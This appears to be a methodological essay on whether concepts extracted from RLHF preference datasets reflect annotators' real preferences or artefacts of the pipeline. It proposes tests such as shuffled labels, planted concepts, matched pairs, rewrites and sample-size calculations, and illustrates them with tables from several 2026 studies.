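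*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research to argue that human annotators often construct a preference on the spot from whatever seems important at the time, and sometimes answer without having any preference. The paper reports systematic inconsistency in two datasets of human feedback. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A pipeline can't find a stable, specific reason for a label if the annotator didn't have one.

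Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, but they expect preferences to be less stable on value-laden or unfamiliar questions. If so, the most reliable labels will often be those that generic concepts explain well, while many labels that might reveal specific values will be noisy.

They also point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each may apply their own meaning consistently, so repeating the questions wouldn't reveal the disagreement. A pipeline that returns "helpful" would be correct about all three annotators without showing how they differ.

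The written explanations in Community Alignment give some idea of what annotators had in mind. Of these explanations, 60.4% matched at least one of the pair's four active SAE features, compared with 33.3% for random inactive features. Some were specific, such as one that preferred a bike tour answer because its list format made the route easier to follow, which matched a feature for itemised lists. Others were generic, such as one that praised "helpful and practical tips" for booking a flight, which matched the feature for concrete, practical suggestions.

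The gap between 60.4% and 33.3% shows that the features track differences that people notice, but those differences may not have caused their choices. An annotator who chose on impression and then looked for a justification would probably also mention a visible difference. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that people struggle to describe their own reasoning. Their language model judge also ignored direction, so an annotator's explanation that they liked a mention of AI would match the feature "does not discuss AI". Experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that people do have some insight into their reasons, because predictions improved after participants corrected the model's inferences about them.

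### Opposite preferences under one label

A generic label can fit two datasets even when people want opposite things in them. On Arena, refusing a request lowers the predicted win rate by 31 points. In HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowers it by 14 points, and in PKU-SafeRLHF, fulfilling a harmful request lowers it by 34 points. "Gives the more helpful response" could describe the choices in all three datasets if "helpful" means compliance on Arena and sensible refusal in the other two.

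The prompts differ between these datasets, so the contrast could partly reflect what users asked for. However, Movva and colleagues checked the Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and found that the refusals were appropriate because the users had made toxic requests. Annotators usually chose the response that complied.

The datasets also conflict on concepts other than refusal. Movva and colleagues tested 12 fairly general concepts across datasets and found that Reddit users liked a critical stance, while Community Alignment annotators disliked it. An informal tone was popular on Arena, but the largest effect on PRISM was a preference against it.

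Combining datasets can hide these conflicts. Suppose a developer pools 10,000 pairs from Arena with 10,000 from HH-RLHF, and exactly one of the two responses is a refusal in 1,600 of the Arena pairs and 900 of the HH-RLHF pairs. With the effects above and no adjustment for length, refusing gets −496 net votes from Arena and +126 from HH-RLHF. The pooled effect is −15 points, which suggests a mild dislike of refusals and matches neither group's preference. Concepts that both groups like would keep their full effect, and these tend to be generic, such as answering directly.

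Averaging over annotators can do the same within one dataset. Movva and colleagues estimated the average strength (β) of each preference on Community Alignment and how much it varied between annotators (τ). If individual preferences follow a normal distribution, as their model assumes, β and τ determine the share of annotators whose preference is opposite to the average.

| Feature | β | τ | Share leaning the other way |
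|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, concrete and practical suggestions | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Paragraphs instead of lists | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |

The preference for direct, practical suggestions is the broadest of the three, since almost everyone shares it. That makes it the safest summary of the group and the least useful for telling annotators' preferences apart.

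A label's meaning can also change with the topic. In the data of Vodrahalli and colleagues, "concise" often referred to compact code or brief explanations of code in conversations about computer science. Humour and engagement hardly mattered in those conversations but mattered much more in conversations about the arts. Clarity would still come first in a list for the whole dataset, because technical questions are so common.

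### When a true list is a poor answer

Whether a generic list is good enough depends on what the reader wants to know. "Clear and direct" may be enough to predict which of two answers will win a vote. A developer choosing between Arena and HH-RLHF as training data would learn almost nothing from it, because people in both datasets prefer direct answers. The difference in how the two groups treat refusals would matter far more to that developer.

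Developers may also want to know how a dataset will change their own model. Fluent language has the largest effect in the Tulu-3 data, at 43 points, but a model that already writes fluently will produce few pairs of answers that differ in fluency, so rewarding fluency could have one of the smallest effects on that model. A rarer preference, such as one for complying with toxic requests, could change its behaviour a great deal.

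Someone who wants to understand the annotators faces a different problem. If every response to a grieving user is secular, we can't infer from the votes whether the annotators want a religious answer, even if "warm and clear" explains those votes completely and accurately.

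## Tests that separate a property of the data from an artefact of the method

Researchers can find out whether a generic list of concepts comes from the data or from the pipeline by changing one thing at a time, such as the labels, the proposer or the responses, and checking what happens to the list. Most of these tests only require another run on existing data.

### Random labels

The simplest test is to shuffle the labels, choosing at random which response in each pair counts as preferred. Any concept the pipeline then returns must come from the method or from the text of the responses.

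Researchers should record both the wording of the concepts and their scores. ICAI's proposer must explain any label it is given, so it may write "clear and thorough" as often for shuffled labels as for real ones. If it does, the phrase's presence among the candidates is not evidence of a preference, but an accuracy well above 50% on the real labels still could be.

In the running example of 10,000 pairs, "clearer" gets 1,400 net votes. With shuffled labels, a concept that separates 7,000 pairs would average zero net votes with a standard deviation of 84, and the best of 400 unrelated concepts this frequent would typically reach about 250, far below 1,400. For a concept that separates 40 pairs, the standard deviation is only about 6, so ranking by net votes puts frequent concepts first even when the labels are random. A generic list from shuffled labels could therefore come from either the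 proposer or the ranking. If the unranked candidates include plenty of narrow concepts, the ranking is responsible.

*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) applies the test in another field, the diagnosis of dementia from brain recordings. It shuffled the diagnoses 100 times and refitted the classifier each time. The classifier separated Alzheimer's patients from healthy people with an AUC of 0.860 on the real diagnoses, compared with an average of 0.507 on the shuffled ones (p = 0.0099). It separated Alzheimer's from another form of dementia with an AUC of 0.670, above the chance level of 0.5, but the p-value was 0.099, which implies that about nine of the 100 shuffles did at least as well.

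Some of these tests gave all the recordings from one patient the same shuffled diagnosis. Votes by one annotator aren't independent either, so tests on preference data should preserve that dependence. They can do this by reversing all of an annotator's labels or none of them.

Shuffling the labels shows whether a result depends on them, but not why. If annotators choose longer answers, the concept "thorough" will look accurate on the real labels but not on shuffled ones, just as it would if they cared about thoroughness. The EEG paper also notes that its test doesn't rule out confounding.

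### Proposers with no data, and different proposers

A researcher can also give the proposer a one-line description of the dataset, such as "votes between two chatbot answers", and ask it to list what people probably preferred. The proposer would have suggested the concepts on this list without seeing the data. They may still be true of the data, but the pipeline hasn't discovered them. A second run with the response pairs but no labels shows which concepts come from the text of the responses alone.

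PopAlign, one of the comparison methods in the ICAI experiments, works without labels, and its principles matched the original AlpacaEval labels about as well as ICAI's did. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) includes a related control for ExperiGen, a system that proposes hypotheses and tests them on data. Predictions based on those hypotheses beat those of a language model that had seen no examples, or only three, by 10% to 12%. The paper concludes that the hypotheses add predictive value beyond the model's prior knowledge. But the control doesn't show whether the model would have written much the same list of hypotheses without data, because it only measures how well a model predicts without such a list.

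Another test is to give the same pairs to a different proposer. If one model returns "clear and thorough" and another returns "names the form to file", the first result is at least partly due to the proposer. Agreement is harder to interpret, because models from different developers tend to favour the same words.

Movva and colleagues made two similar checks on WIMHF with HH-RLHF, changing the embedding model in one and the random seed in the other. They matched each feature from the original run with the feature in the new run that had the most similar description, and found the pairs very alike. But every feature has a nearest match, even if it is a poor one, and generic descriptions would match each other easily. In one published pair, the original description is about withholding instructions for a harmful or rude action, and its match is about brief answers without specific information.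 The new run seems to have kept the broad part of the concept and lost the part about harm.

### Random features

Shuffling the labels can't change WIMHF's features or their names, because the method uses labels only in its last step. Researchers can test the features themselves by comparing the trained SAE with one that has learned less.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues ran tests of this kind in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using SAEs trained on the internal activity of language models. In one control, the patterns in the dictionary kept their random starting values while the rest of the SAE trained. In another, the patterns could move only a little from those values. A third kept the encoder at its random starting values, so chance determined which texts activated each feature.

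| Measure | Trained SAEs | SAEs with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing a model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A high interpretability score therefore doesn't show that an SAE has learned the real structure of the data. These dictionaries had over 70,000 features, so the result may not apply to WIMHF, which has 32. But it would be easy to run the same control on WIMHF by counting how many features of a partly random SAE receive a valid name.

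Movva and colleagues made a weaker version of this comparison. Across seven datasets, an average of 19.6 of the SAE's 32 features got a statistically valid name. Without the SAE, an average of 12.7 of the 32 embedding dimensions that varied most also got one. The SAE clearly helps, but a valid name isn't strong evidence that its training has isolated a distinct property.

### An empty principle

The natural baseline for the validator is the empty principle "choose the better response", which could match about 70% of people's choices. A concept with 70% accuracy may therefore add nothing.

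Comparing the two principles on pairs where their votes conflict is a better test than comparing their overall accuracies, because they may apply to different pairs. Suppose "clear and thorough" and "the better response" both get votes in 7,000 pairs and point to different responses in 700 of them. Exactly one principle matches the label in each of those 700 pairs. If "clear and thorough" is right in 350, it is no better than the empty principle. If it is right in 420, the test statistic is 5.3, and the concept contains information that the validator's general taste doesn't.

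A concept that fails this test may still be true. Annotators may want exactly what the validator considers better, and the votes can't show whether they reflect a real preference for clarity or a shared general impression. But if the concept fails, the pipeline has no evidence that "clear and thorough" is a more accurate label than any other synonym for "good".

### Matched pairs and known concepts

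To test for a confounder, researchers can keep only pairs in which the two responses have similar length and formatting, then measure the concept's accuracy again. In the earlier example where annotators cared only about length, the accuracy of "thorough" would fall from 58% to 50%. If the accuracy stays above 50%, length and formatting can't fully explain it, although other properties still might.

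Matching discards a lot of data. If one pair in ten qualifies, "clearer" would still separate about 700 pairs, but "names the form to file" would separate only four. A concept could then lose significance just because the sample is too small, so the change in accuracy matters more.

*DynaCF* (2026) creates matched responses instead of searching for them. It rewrites the preferred response to neutralise formatting, wordiness or tone while keeping the relevant content, then checks whether a reward model now prefers the other response. If the preference flips in many of the pairs that support the concept "clear and thorough", the reward model was probably responding to surface style.

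A related test measures what a concept adds to a regression that already includes other concepts. Researchers can enter length, formatting and the generic concepts first, then add a specific concept and examine its coefficient rather than the overall accuracy. They can also enter the specific concepts first. If a generic concept such as "clear and thorough" then has no effect, it was probably a summary of the specific ones.

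Movva and colleagues used this approach on Chatbot Arena, where responses that avoided sexual content had a win rate 14 points lower. This wasn't just the dislike of refusals, because the effect persisted after they controlled for the refusal feature and didn't change when they removed all pairs in which either response explicitly refused. Like any control, this can't rule out alternatives that nobody has measured.

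### Rewriting one property

Matching and regression only analyse existing pairs. A stronger test changes one property of a response and observes whether the preference changes.

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of reward models this way. A language model added the named property to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. An explanation passed if the first edit raised the reward and the second lowered it. They used 300 pairs for each reward model, with three explanations per pair, from three sources:

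- an earlier method that selects from predefined attributes such as correctness, clarity and informativeness
- GPT-4o, which wrote its own explanations
- smaller models that He and colleagues had trained on feedback from such edits

| Reward model | Predefined attributes | GPT-4o | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21% | 36% | 44–48% |
| Skywork | 23% | 35% | 38–41% |
| RM-Mistral | 19% | 38% | 43–45% |

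Most explanations failed, even though they sounded plausible for the pair. The broad attributes failed most often, but not necessarily because they were broad. A small edit may not be enough to change a quality like informativeness. For comparison, 25% of explanations would pass by chance if arbitrary edits were equally likely to raise or lower the reward, independently of each other.

Passing doesn't make a concept specific either. The explanation "Presents the answer in a cleaner, more organized format" passed, but it would fit many datasets.

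The main weakness of rewriting is that it rarely changes only one property. In one example from He and colleagues, the prompt is "Why can cattle fly?" and the property is answering directly before giving context. The original answer is confused and suggests that cattle have wings. The edit adds "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the reward rises from 0.30 to 3.03. But the edit also makes the answer clearer and more accurate, so the gain can't be credited to directness alone. A cleaner edit in the other direction moves a correct answer from the start to the end, and the reward falls from 7.06 to 5.75.

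*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) treats perfect edits of this kind as unattainable and uses language model rewrites as approximations. Length is especially difficult because, as *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) points out, it is very hard to shorten a response from length 100 to length 50 without changing anything else.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing the rewrite with a control. For wordiness, emojis and exclamation marks, *BiasReducer* subtracts the effect of a matched rewrite that doesn't target the property, which removes the effect of changes common to all rewriting. He and colleagues also describe a 2024 method by Reber and colleagues that uses a second rewrite to correct for such changes.

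Reward models can score a rewritten response immediately, but measuring human preferences for it requires new votes. A reward model trained on the old votes isn't a full substitute, because it may have learned a confounder instead of the real reason. New votes show whether the property affects choices between the edited responses, but they can't prove that it was the original annotators' reason.

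### Planting a rare concept

If a pipeline returns only generic concepts, researchers need to know whether it could have found a specific one. They can check by adding a known pattern to the data and running the pipeline without specifying what to look for.

The test in which Jiang and colleagues added ten texts with artificial correlations to 990 ordinary ones is an example. The ordinary texts came from the Pile, a large collection used to train language models. A language model wrote the ten planted texts in one of three forms:

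- Croatian with many emojis
- discussion of baseball rules in slang
- conservative economic opinions in an academic tone

The third form contains two correlations, one between economics and academic tone and one between economics and conservative views.

Their method scored every pair of SAE features by normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how much more often two properties occur together than chance would predict:

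NPMI = log[P(both) ÷ (P(first) × P(second))] ÷ −log P(both)

Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) is 0 for statistically independent properties and 1 for properties that only ever occur together, however rare they are. If ten of 1,000 texts are in Croatian, all ten have emojis, and ten other texts also have emojis, the NPMI is 0.85. Keeping only high-scoring pairs whose names are unrelated in meaning then removed obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

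The SAE method recovered all the planted correlations, while a language model that read the texts in ten different orders found them in only some of those orders. The order mattered even though the prompt asked for up to ten correlations, "even if small", and the researchers had turned off the model's random sampling.

A repeat of the test used 10,000 texts, of which between 0.1% and 1% were planted. The SAE method again recovered the correlations, and the share of relevant pairs among its results rose with the number of planted texts. The language model read the texts in ten batches of 1,000, and the table shows the number of batches in which it found each correlation.

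| Planted correlation | 0.2% planted | 0.5% planted | 1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Baseball rules and slang | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Economics and conservative views | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The language model was unreliable, but at 0.5% and above it found each of the four correlations in at least one batch. A pipeline that kept every suggestion would therefore have had all four among its candidates, while one that kept only suggestions found in most batches would have lost all four at 0.5%.

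The comparison somewhat favours the SAE. The language model could return only ten correlations per batch, while the SAE method produces a long list of feature pairs that a person has to read. The researchers also used keywords to decide whether a feature was relevant, and a feature for Russian counted towards Croatian. Croatian text full of emojis is also much easier to notice than a slight preference for answers that name a form.

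SAEs can miss rare patterns too, even when they reconstruct the data well. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some active in 6% of samples and others in fewer than one in 100,000. Three of the four SAE designs they tested explained 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth recovered 43%.

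For preference data, researchers could plant a rule in the labels. They might take 100 real pairs in which only one response names a form, set the labels so that this response wins 90 of them, then run the method and record the last stage at which the concept appears. If the concept is never among the candidates, the proposer missed it. If it is among the candidates but not on the final list, merging or scoring removed it. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) similarly plants causal mechanisms, keeping the variables of real datasets but generating new observations from rules hidden from the discovery method.

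The planted concept should be as rare as the ones researchers hope to find. ICAI's artificial preferences and Obj-Disco's known objectives applied to large parts of the data, so recovering them is only weak evidence that a method can find rare concepts. A successful test shows that the pipeline can find such a concept, but the real data may not contain one.

### How many pairs a rare concept needs

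A pipeline can also miss a specific concept because the dataset is too small for the concept to reach statistical significance. Suppose the pipeline tests 400 candidates. At the usual 5% standard, about 20 would pass by chance even if all were meaningless. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing 5% by the number of tests, which raises the threshold for the test statistic from about 2 to 3.84.

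For a concept with accuracy *a* that separates *n* pairs, the expected test statistic is (2*a* − 1)·√*n*. The concept has about an even chance of detection when this equals the threshold:

*n* = (3.84 ÷ (2*a* − 1))²

At 70% accuracy, *n* is about 92. If the concept separates 0.5% of pairs, the dataset must contain about 92 ÷ 0.005 = 18,400 pairs.

| Accuracy | Relevant pairs for an even chance | Dataset size at 0.5% prevalence | Dataset size for an 80% chance |
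|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 368 | 73,600 | 108,600 |
| 70% | 92 | 18,400 | 26,600 |
| 90% | 23 | 4,600 | 6,000 |

A smaller dataset can't show that specific concepts are absent. With 5,000 pairs, the 70% concept would separate about 25 and have a less than 1% chance of being detected. When Findeis and colleagues tested 400 candidates on 1,000 pairs, a concept this rare would have separated about five. Even if it got all five right, it couldn't have passed the corrected test, which requires at least 14 pairs even with no errors. These figures assume that the validator makes no mistakes.

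Researchers need fewer pairs if they test fewer concepts. If they find a candidate concept in one dataset and test only that concept in another, they need 24 relevant pairs, or about 4,800 pairs in total, for a 50% chance of detecting the effect. They can also collect more tax questions, or create relevant pairs by rewriting responses. If people chose the rewritten response 70% of the time, about 47 new votes, each on a different pair, would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

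### Interpreting "prefers clear and thorough answers"

Suppose a pipeline reads 20,000 preference pairs and returns "prefers clear and thorough answers". Each possible explanation predicts a different pattern of results.

| Explanation | Results that would support it |
|---|---|
| Annotators do prefer such answers | The accuracy falls to 50% with shuffled labels but holds up in matched pairs. The concept beats "the better response" where the two conflict, and people choose rewrites that are clearer and more thorough at the same length. |
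| The proposer suggests the phrase by habit | The phrase appears without data and with shuffled labels. Narrow concepts, including a planted one, are missing from the candidates, but another proposer finds them. |
| The score favours frequent concepts | The candidates include narrow concepts with strong evidence, but the ranking drops them. Ranking by lowest plausible accuracy restores them. |
| The validator votes by general impression | The concept does no better than "the better response" where the two conflict. |
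| Length or style is a confounder | The accuracy falls to 50% with shuffled labels and also in matched pairs. Rewrites of equal length don't change people's choices. |

Several explanations can be true at once. For example, the phrase might appear even without data, and its accuracy might be 62% on the real labels, 50% on shuffled ones and 57% in matched pairs. It might also beat the empty principle, while the pipeline proposes a planted preference for naming forms but leaves it off the final list. Then the annotators probably do favour clear and thorough answers, although length or style accounts for some of the apparent effect. The proposer would have suggested the phrase anyway, so its appearance on the list was not a discovery. The scoring rule is also excluding narrower concepts, so the developer should look further down the ranking.

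If the pipeline recovers planted concepts as rare as those of interest but finds no real ones, it becomes more credible that its broad concepts reflect the data rather than the method. The pipeline can still miss concepts that are subtler than the planted ones, or properties that never differ between the responses.

Of these tests, only rewriting can show that clarity causes people's choices, and only if the edit changes little else. Movva and colleagues note that a model can learn a feature whether or not it causes people's preferences. A developer who wants to predict what a reward model will learn can therefore use a reliable correlation, but one who wants to give people better answers needs to know what those people are responding to.
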